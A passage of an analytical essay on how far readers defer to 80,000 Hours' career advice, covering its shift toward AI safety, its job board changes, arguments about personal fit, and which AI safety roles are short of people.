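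The narrow mission is defensible, but what is best for the mission may not be best for the reader. One participant in the discussion accepted that discouraging many people might be worth it if one person who needed a push went on to do something extraordinary, though this trade-off left "a bad taste". Another doubted even this, because people with a real chance of success may be put off early by advice that shows little concern for them if they fail.

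Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was just as torn in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session from November 2019. He thought EA should probably use simple messages about what talented graduates should do, but that these have the side effect of making people who try and don't succeed feel bad about themselves. He didn't know how to prevent this.

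Aidan O'Gara, commenting in the same session, had stopped expecting 80,000 Hours to provide a career plan and was much happier as a result. O'Gara guessed that 99% of people had almost no chance in the nine priority paths of the time, and suggested that they start from their own skills and connections and ask which useful careers they could plausibly enter. Mayer agreed that a high-impact career takes a lot of independent thought but replied that the paths were broader than O'Gara supposed. AI policy, for example, included graduate school, 161 vacancies then on the job board, and congressional staff jobs that the board did not list.

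Both could be right, because a path that includes graduate school is fairly easy to start, but most people who start it may never get the senior jobs that justify its place on the list. About 18 months later, O'Gara found much less frustration about careers on the Forum and partly credited 80,000 Hours' newer advice for a wider audience.

### How far the evidence goes

Nearly all of these accounts come from people who chose to write. Those who deferred and did well have little reason to post about it, so the problem may look worse on the Forum than it is. Some of the worst cases may also be missing, because people who gave up on EA altogether mostly don't post either. The commenter who defended deference at greatest length under Melchin's post also thought that many people in EA defer too much to one another and too little to outside experts, which is some evidence that the problem is real.

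Ajeya Cotra found that 80,000 Hours had overstated its effect on career changes by a factor of two, which counts against the idea that readers simply obey it. When 80,000 Hours reviewed its records, five of the changes it had rated most highly no longer met its standard. Staff concluded that they had been too optimistic about how easy it is to change someone's career path, especially if the person already had ties to EA, because the community often helps people change careers without 80,000 Hours.

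This makes the website less influential than its staff had believed, but people may still defer heavily to friends and colleagues in EA, as Melchin and Ngo describe. People who have done well may also forget how much they once relied on others' opinions.

80,000 Hours reaches a large part of the movement. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 reports that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named it as important for getting involved in EA, more than any other factor (80,000 Hours, 2025). When asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, 34% mentioned 80,000 Hours, second only to personal connections. The organisation says it framed the review more positively than it otherwise would have. These figures don't measure deference, because an article can also influence people by giving them good reasons.

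A 2022 user survey by 80,000 Hours provides more direct evidence. The organisation recruited respondents largely through its own newsletter, podcast and website, and through lists that included people it knew it had helped. 61% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had influenced their careers more than any other EA resource. AI had topped its ranking for six years, and respondents could choose as many problems as they liked, yet only 59% put AI safety and policy among the most pressing. Almost half chose climate change. If these readers had simply adopted the ranking, nearly all would have chosen AI. However, some may not have known the ranking, since 28% had little or no engagement with EA.

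In the same survey, half of the respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased the impact of their careers. Only 26 people, about 1%, said it had reduced their impact, and they tended to mention demoralisation or a career that suited them badly. The true share is probably higher, because people the advice had hurt were less likely to still be reading the newsletter.

Personal advice could correct some of these mistakes, but few newcomers get it. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advising in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications. Its website had 6.6 million visits that year.

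A better test would be to have newcomers rank problems and careers, with reasons, before they read the site and again a year later. Researchers could then check whether those who had changed their minds could explain why. Nobody appears to have run such a test, and it would miss mistakes like Melchin's unless researchers also asked newcomers what they had heard from their friends.

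## Applying the guidance to the AI safety rankings

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from advanced AI as the top problem since 2016, and it has become much firmer about that ranking. In its May 2026 strategy, it calls the existential-scale issues created by advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". Its examples are AI systems that seek power for themselves, extreme concentration of power, and biological threats that AI makes worse.

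The strategy gives no figure for the margin, which readers need in order to weigh the ranking against personal fit. Staff do state their assumptions, so readers can see where they might disagree. Staff care about wellbeing impartially and think that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things anyone can do. They expect that AI will probably be able to do the most economically valuable intellectual work by 2040, and perhaps much sooner. They think this could end in extinction or a permanent loss of control, that only a few thousand people are working on these risks, and that those people can still shape the laws and norms. Rapid progress in AI supports the forecast, but a career choice also depends on whether one more person can reduce the risk, and the progress is little evidence of that.

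### Corrections that went too far

From about 2017 to 2019, 80,000 Hours gave its most engaged readers the impression that it cared about AI and little else. One EA Forum post from November 2019 described it as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". In the informal poll of early 2020, engaged community members overestimated the value staff put on AI careers two- to fivefold. They also thought staff wanted about twice as large a share of the EA community working on AI as staff actually did.

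Staff decided against the obvious remedy, a post announcing that most people in EA should not work on AI, because their correction about earning to give had overshot and AI was still their top priority. Instead, they published broader lists of problems and careers. They also interviewed Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for a podcast released that July (80,000 Hours, 2020). Garfinkel thought that AI was among the best things to work on but that the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny.

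By July 2022 staff thought their recent articles were more likely to have underemphasised AI than overemphasised it. They cited no second poll, so this was only an impression, but it is plausible because even a mild correction could overshoot. Suppose staff think AI work is twice as valuable as other long-term work, an engaged reader believes they consider it six times as valuable, and a newcomer believes they value the two equally. An article that leads both readers to halve their estimates moves the engaged reader to three times, which is closer to the staff's actual view, and the newcomer to half, which is further from it.

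Staff opinion also kept changing. A description that overstated the organisation's commitment to AI in 2020 might be fairly accurate for 2026.

Advice on who should attempt technical AI safety research changed after some people had acted on it. In 2017 advisers discussed this path with people before properly working out how strong a candidate needed to be. In early 2018 some key people in the field told the advisers that a candidate should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so machine learning PhD programmes. By the end of that year the standard in the career review was the top ten, and staff were still unsure.

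Some of the people advised in 2017 were still following the old recommendations, and staff did not trust the new ones enough to suggest switching. But most were doing graduate study in machine learning, which is also good preparation for AI policy, engineering and earning to give. Anyone who relies on a threshold like this is safer with a next step that would still be worth taking if the threshold is wrong.

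### The decision to concentrate on AI

80,000 Hours already ranked AI first, so its 2025 change was mainly in how it used its staff. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it announced that it would put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all intellectual tasks better than humans. Staff thought that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that people had a chance to influence it before laws and norms were in place. They also lacked the capacity to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. Older articles on other problems would stay online, but the organisation would do little or no new research into careers unrelated to AI.

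Staff called the decision a bet that might not pay off. In early 2026 they changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" because they now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

They also wrote that they still didn't think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI. One exception might be a person who would do far better in a highly paid job. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* suggests that such a person may contribute more to a problem by donating than by working on it directly.

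A biologist might be another exception, though the focus on AI includes some work on other problems. Staff ask how much a piece of work would help AI go better, even if it is on something else, and biosecurity often qualifies. In 80,000 Hours' *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* (2026), for instance, Richard Moulange discusses a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which AI models scored 45% and top human virologists 22%. But some biological risks would be serious even without AI. James Smith told 80,000 Hours about the danger of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules. Many immune systems might fail to recognise them. He thinks the problem is on a par with AI safety for people with the right skills, and fewer than ten people were working on it full-time. Smith's comparison with AI safety deserves some caution, since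 he runs a fund that was hiring.

A commenter called Rocky, replying to 80,000 Hours' announcement on the EA Forum, was convinced that the new direction was valuable but wanted a separate organisation to pursue it. Rocky argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a trusted name and advice that covered many problems, and that newer, smaller projects could not replace it quickly. It had also helped people who weren't ready to accept one view of the future. Rocky added that even if transformative AI were five years away, the world would need nuclear and biosecurity specialists to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

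A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate AI website and might still create one, but that this would not settle what to do with the existing site and staff. They said the existing site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was, and they wanted to be honest about that. They agreed that nuclear and biological risks remained important, and thought the older articles and the career guide would still help readers sceptical about AI. Staying broad, they added, might also mean failing to reach new audiences who cared about AI.

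The point about honesty is a good one, because an organisation that thinks one problem is far ahead of the rest would mislead readers by presenting them all as roughly equal. But the older articles will become less useful. Todd had already told readers to trust old pages less, and staff are now updating the AI pages but not most of the others. A reader who compares AI with global health on the site is increasingly comparing new research with old. Staff who have stopped studying the alternatives are also less likely to notice if one of them improves.

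### What the job board stopped listing

80,000 Hours' job board kept a broader focus than the rest of the organisation until July 2026, when its manager, Conor Barnes, explained in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. Recent AI models had improved faster than Barnes expected. Barnes thought transformative AI might well arrive within five years, considered a plateau very unlikely, and doubted that the transition would go well by default. If Barnes is right, making it go well would do more for human health and animal welfare than most jobs aimed at them directly.

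Later evidence supports Barnes on the plateau. 80,000 Hours reported in a video that METR, an independent research group, spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and found the company's AI improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. Barnes accepted that work outside AI was still much more tractable, meaning that extra effort there brings more reliable progress, but thought AI's urgency and importance outweighed this.

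The board still lists junior jobs in the three fields, because Barnes thinks they build career capital. For example, global health and animal charities in EA teach people to reason carefully about probabilities, which is useful in AI safety. The board's staff value these jobs mainly as preparation for work on AI, which may not be why employers advertised them. Short timelines weaken this rationale, since two years of preparation would take up 40% of a five-year window. The board continues to list jobs at every level in biosecurity, nuclear security, building EA and research on broad strategic questions.

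Barnes did not expect to lose much of the audience. Since the 2025 shift, roughly 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on AI-relevant jobs, 4% on a balance, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. This is good evidence that the change would inconvenience few existing users, but little evidence about which jobs do the most good. People can click only on what the board lists, and 80,000 Hours had said in 2025 that it would raise its bar for jobs outside AI. Some people looking for those jobs had probably gone elsewhere.

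Employers may notice the loss more. In an 80,000 Hours survey about the board, the 45 organisations that gave usable answers had found about a fifth of their top candidates through it. If the share is similar for global health charities, one looking for a new director has lost a valuable source of applicants.

Barnes wrote that "we could be wrong" and linked more prominently to three other boards: Probably Good, Animal Advocacy Careers and the EA Opportunity Board. In the Forum thread *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, Barnes added that the right board depends on the job seeker's focus. These boards fill some of the gap that Rocky worried about. A reader who doubts the case for AI would do better to start with them, and has no reason to think less of a senior health job because 80,000 Hours' board doesn't list it.

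### Does fit depend on the problem?

Barnes also answered the objection that some people's best opportunities lie outside AI. Barnes argued that a person's fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the problem, because every field needs operations, strategy and communications. On this view, someone who would be twice as good as the average fundraiser in global health would also be twice as good as the average fundraiser in AI safety. Fit could then be a reason for them to choose fundraising over research, but rarely a reason to work outside AI.

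This is plausible for people early in their careers and for those with general skills. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Todd and Barnes heard from 38 people running AI safety organisations. Several said that a short course or fellowship could teach a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI for many jobs outside technical research. An accountant or event organiser could probably make the move within months.

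People with long experience have more to lose by switching, and the board stopped listing jobs like theirs. Suppose someone runs health programmes and is 1.5 times as good at it as the average person at that level. If they moved to AI safety, they would contribute a fifth as much as the average person in their new role for two years while they learned the field, and match the average after that. Over 20 years they would contribute 92% as much as an average person in the role, but over five years only 68%. AI work would have to be worth about 1.6 times as much as health work to justify the move over 20 years, and 2.2 times as much over five. Short timelines are Barnes's main reason for people to switch, but they also leave less time to make up for the two years spent learning.

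A reader who accepts that AI leads by "a considerable margin" may well think the lead exceeds the required factor of 2.2. But some people are valuable mostly because of things they can't take to a new field, such as twenty years of contacts in health ministries. If the person in the example never got beyond a fifth of the average in AI work, that work would have to be worth 7.5 times as much.

Employers' accounts also suggest that fit depends partly on the problem. Barnes explained on the EA Forum that applicants with great credentials often still aren't right for a job because it needs particular skills and a lot of context in EA or AI safety. 80,000 Hours' career review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that hiring managers rarely find people who combine real management experience with knowledge of AI safety and motivation to work on it. Experienced managers therefore have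 a strong reason to consider AI, where their main skill is scarce, but they can't assume they would be as good at the job as they are at their present one.

Motivation affects how much harm people might do, as well as how hard they work. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours warned that people in some roles, such as those at AI companies, can do a lot of accidental harm unless they stay firmly focused on having a positive impact. Someone who took such a job because it was high on a list, without being persuaded of the risk, would be a worse fit than an employer would expect from their CV.

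Barnes's argument doesn't cover differences in values, which affect how much the work is worth rather than how well a person does it. Someone who gives little weight to future generations, or who cares most about farmed animals, can agree with Barnes about fit and still rank the problems differently. Those values alone don't justify dismissing AI, since a catastrophe would also kill people alive today and transformative AI could change the lives of animals. But if they also doubt that transformative AI will arrive soon, they have little reason to leave a job they do well. Agreement among 80,000 Hours' advisers shouldn't change their minds much, since most of those advisers share its worldview.

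### Choosing between AI jobs

For readers who accept the case for working on AI safety, fit mainly affects the choice of role. Many are drawn first to technical research, but an extra person may help more in another role. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reported the views of Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Kidd finds that research managers are scarce, partly because people who care about AI risk generally want to do research. A good research manager need not be a great researcher, and may have been a project manager or an executive coach. The field also lacks founders, communicators and executives. Someone who has managed and grown a team of more than 30 people could be very useful even without much direct experience of AI.

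Other evidence supports this. 80,000 Hours' career review on scaling organisations cites two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, in which employers had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of AI safety vacancies, found that leadership jobs most often called for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and that research and technical skills mattered little for them. These sources are not fully independent, since the vacancies all came from 80,000 Hours' job board, but the surveys collected answers directly from employers.

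MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found a related shortage of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Organisations without enough supervisors hire very selectively and turn away promising people, and automation is raising hiring standards further. A manager who enables an organisation to take on three more researchers adds the work of all three, whereas one more good applicant for a junior research post may only displace another. This is a strong argument for going into management, but only for people who can do it well. It is of little immediate help to new graduates, who don't yet have the experience.

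Roles can also stop being overlooked. 80,000 Hours sent the article to more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers, so the easier roles on the list may soon attract plenty of applicants. Readers who treat the list as a new ranking would repeat the mistake of those who once all aimed for research.

A better approach is to start from what the person does well. In April 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* described how Avital, a writer, assumed that the field needed only technical talent and money, and went to graduate school for medieval history. Avital later found that AI safety organisations also hire people, run events, raise money and explain their work to outsiders. The article advises readers to ask what people come to them for help with, and what most others seem strangely bad at. A strong writer might then look at communications, a good organiser at operations, and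 someone patient with bureaucracy at governance. Lawsen's fast programmer, who was tempted to become a philosopher, could ask the same questions and decide to stay a programmer.

Roles within a single career path can differ greatly. *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (Gertler, 2026) argues that some roles in the large US policy world are much more promising than others. Much policy changes during short periods when an issue suddenly gets attention, and nobody can reliably predict these periods. Gertler therefore advises people to build expertise and contacts in advance, stay flexible, and avoid long prerequisites such as a PhD if they expect the key decisions within a few years. *The US AI policy landscape*, from 80,000 Hours, adds that many good entry-level jobs have nothing to do with AI, because early on, learning how policy works usually matters more than working on AI.

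Some requirements exclude people regardless of ability. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that most federal jobs require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or travel there regularly. It also says that political and relationship skills matter as much as expertise, and that the risk of accidentally doing harm is higher than in most other governance work. 80,000 Hours adds that many national security jobs require a security clearance and that people in the field must be comfortable working alongside the military. But a background that rules someone out of one route may help them in another. The leaders surveyed in 2025 had trouble finding Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI, as well as good chiefs of staff and people with policy experience.

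Applicants still have to show an employer that they can do the job. The same leaders strongly recommended working in public, through blog posts, videos and projects. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, was more sceptical in a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026). West thought that applicants should clearly demonstrate success in the work they want to be hired for, which usually doesn't involve writing, though a post about recruiting might be one of the better ways to show skill as a recruiter. Someone who hopes to run events for an AI safety organisation would probably learn more, and have more to show, by organising a small event than by publishing an essay about AI risk.
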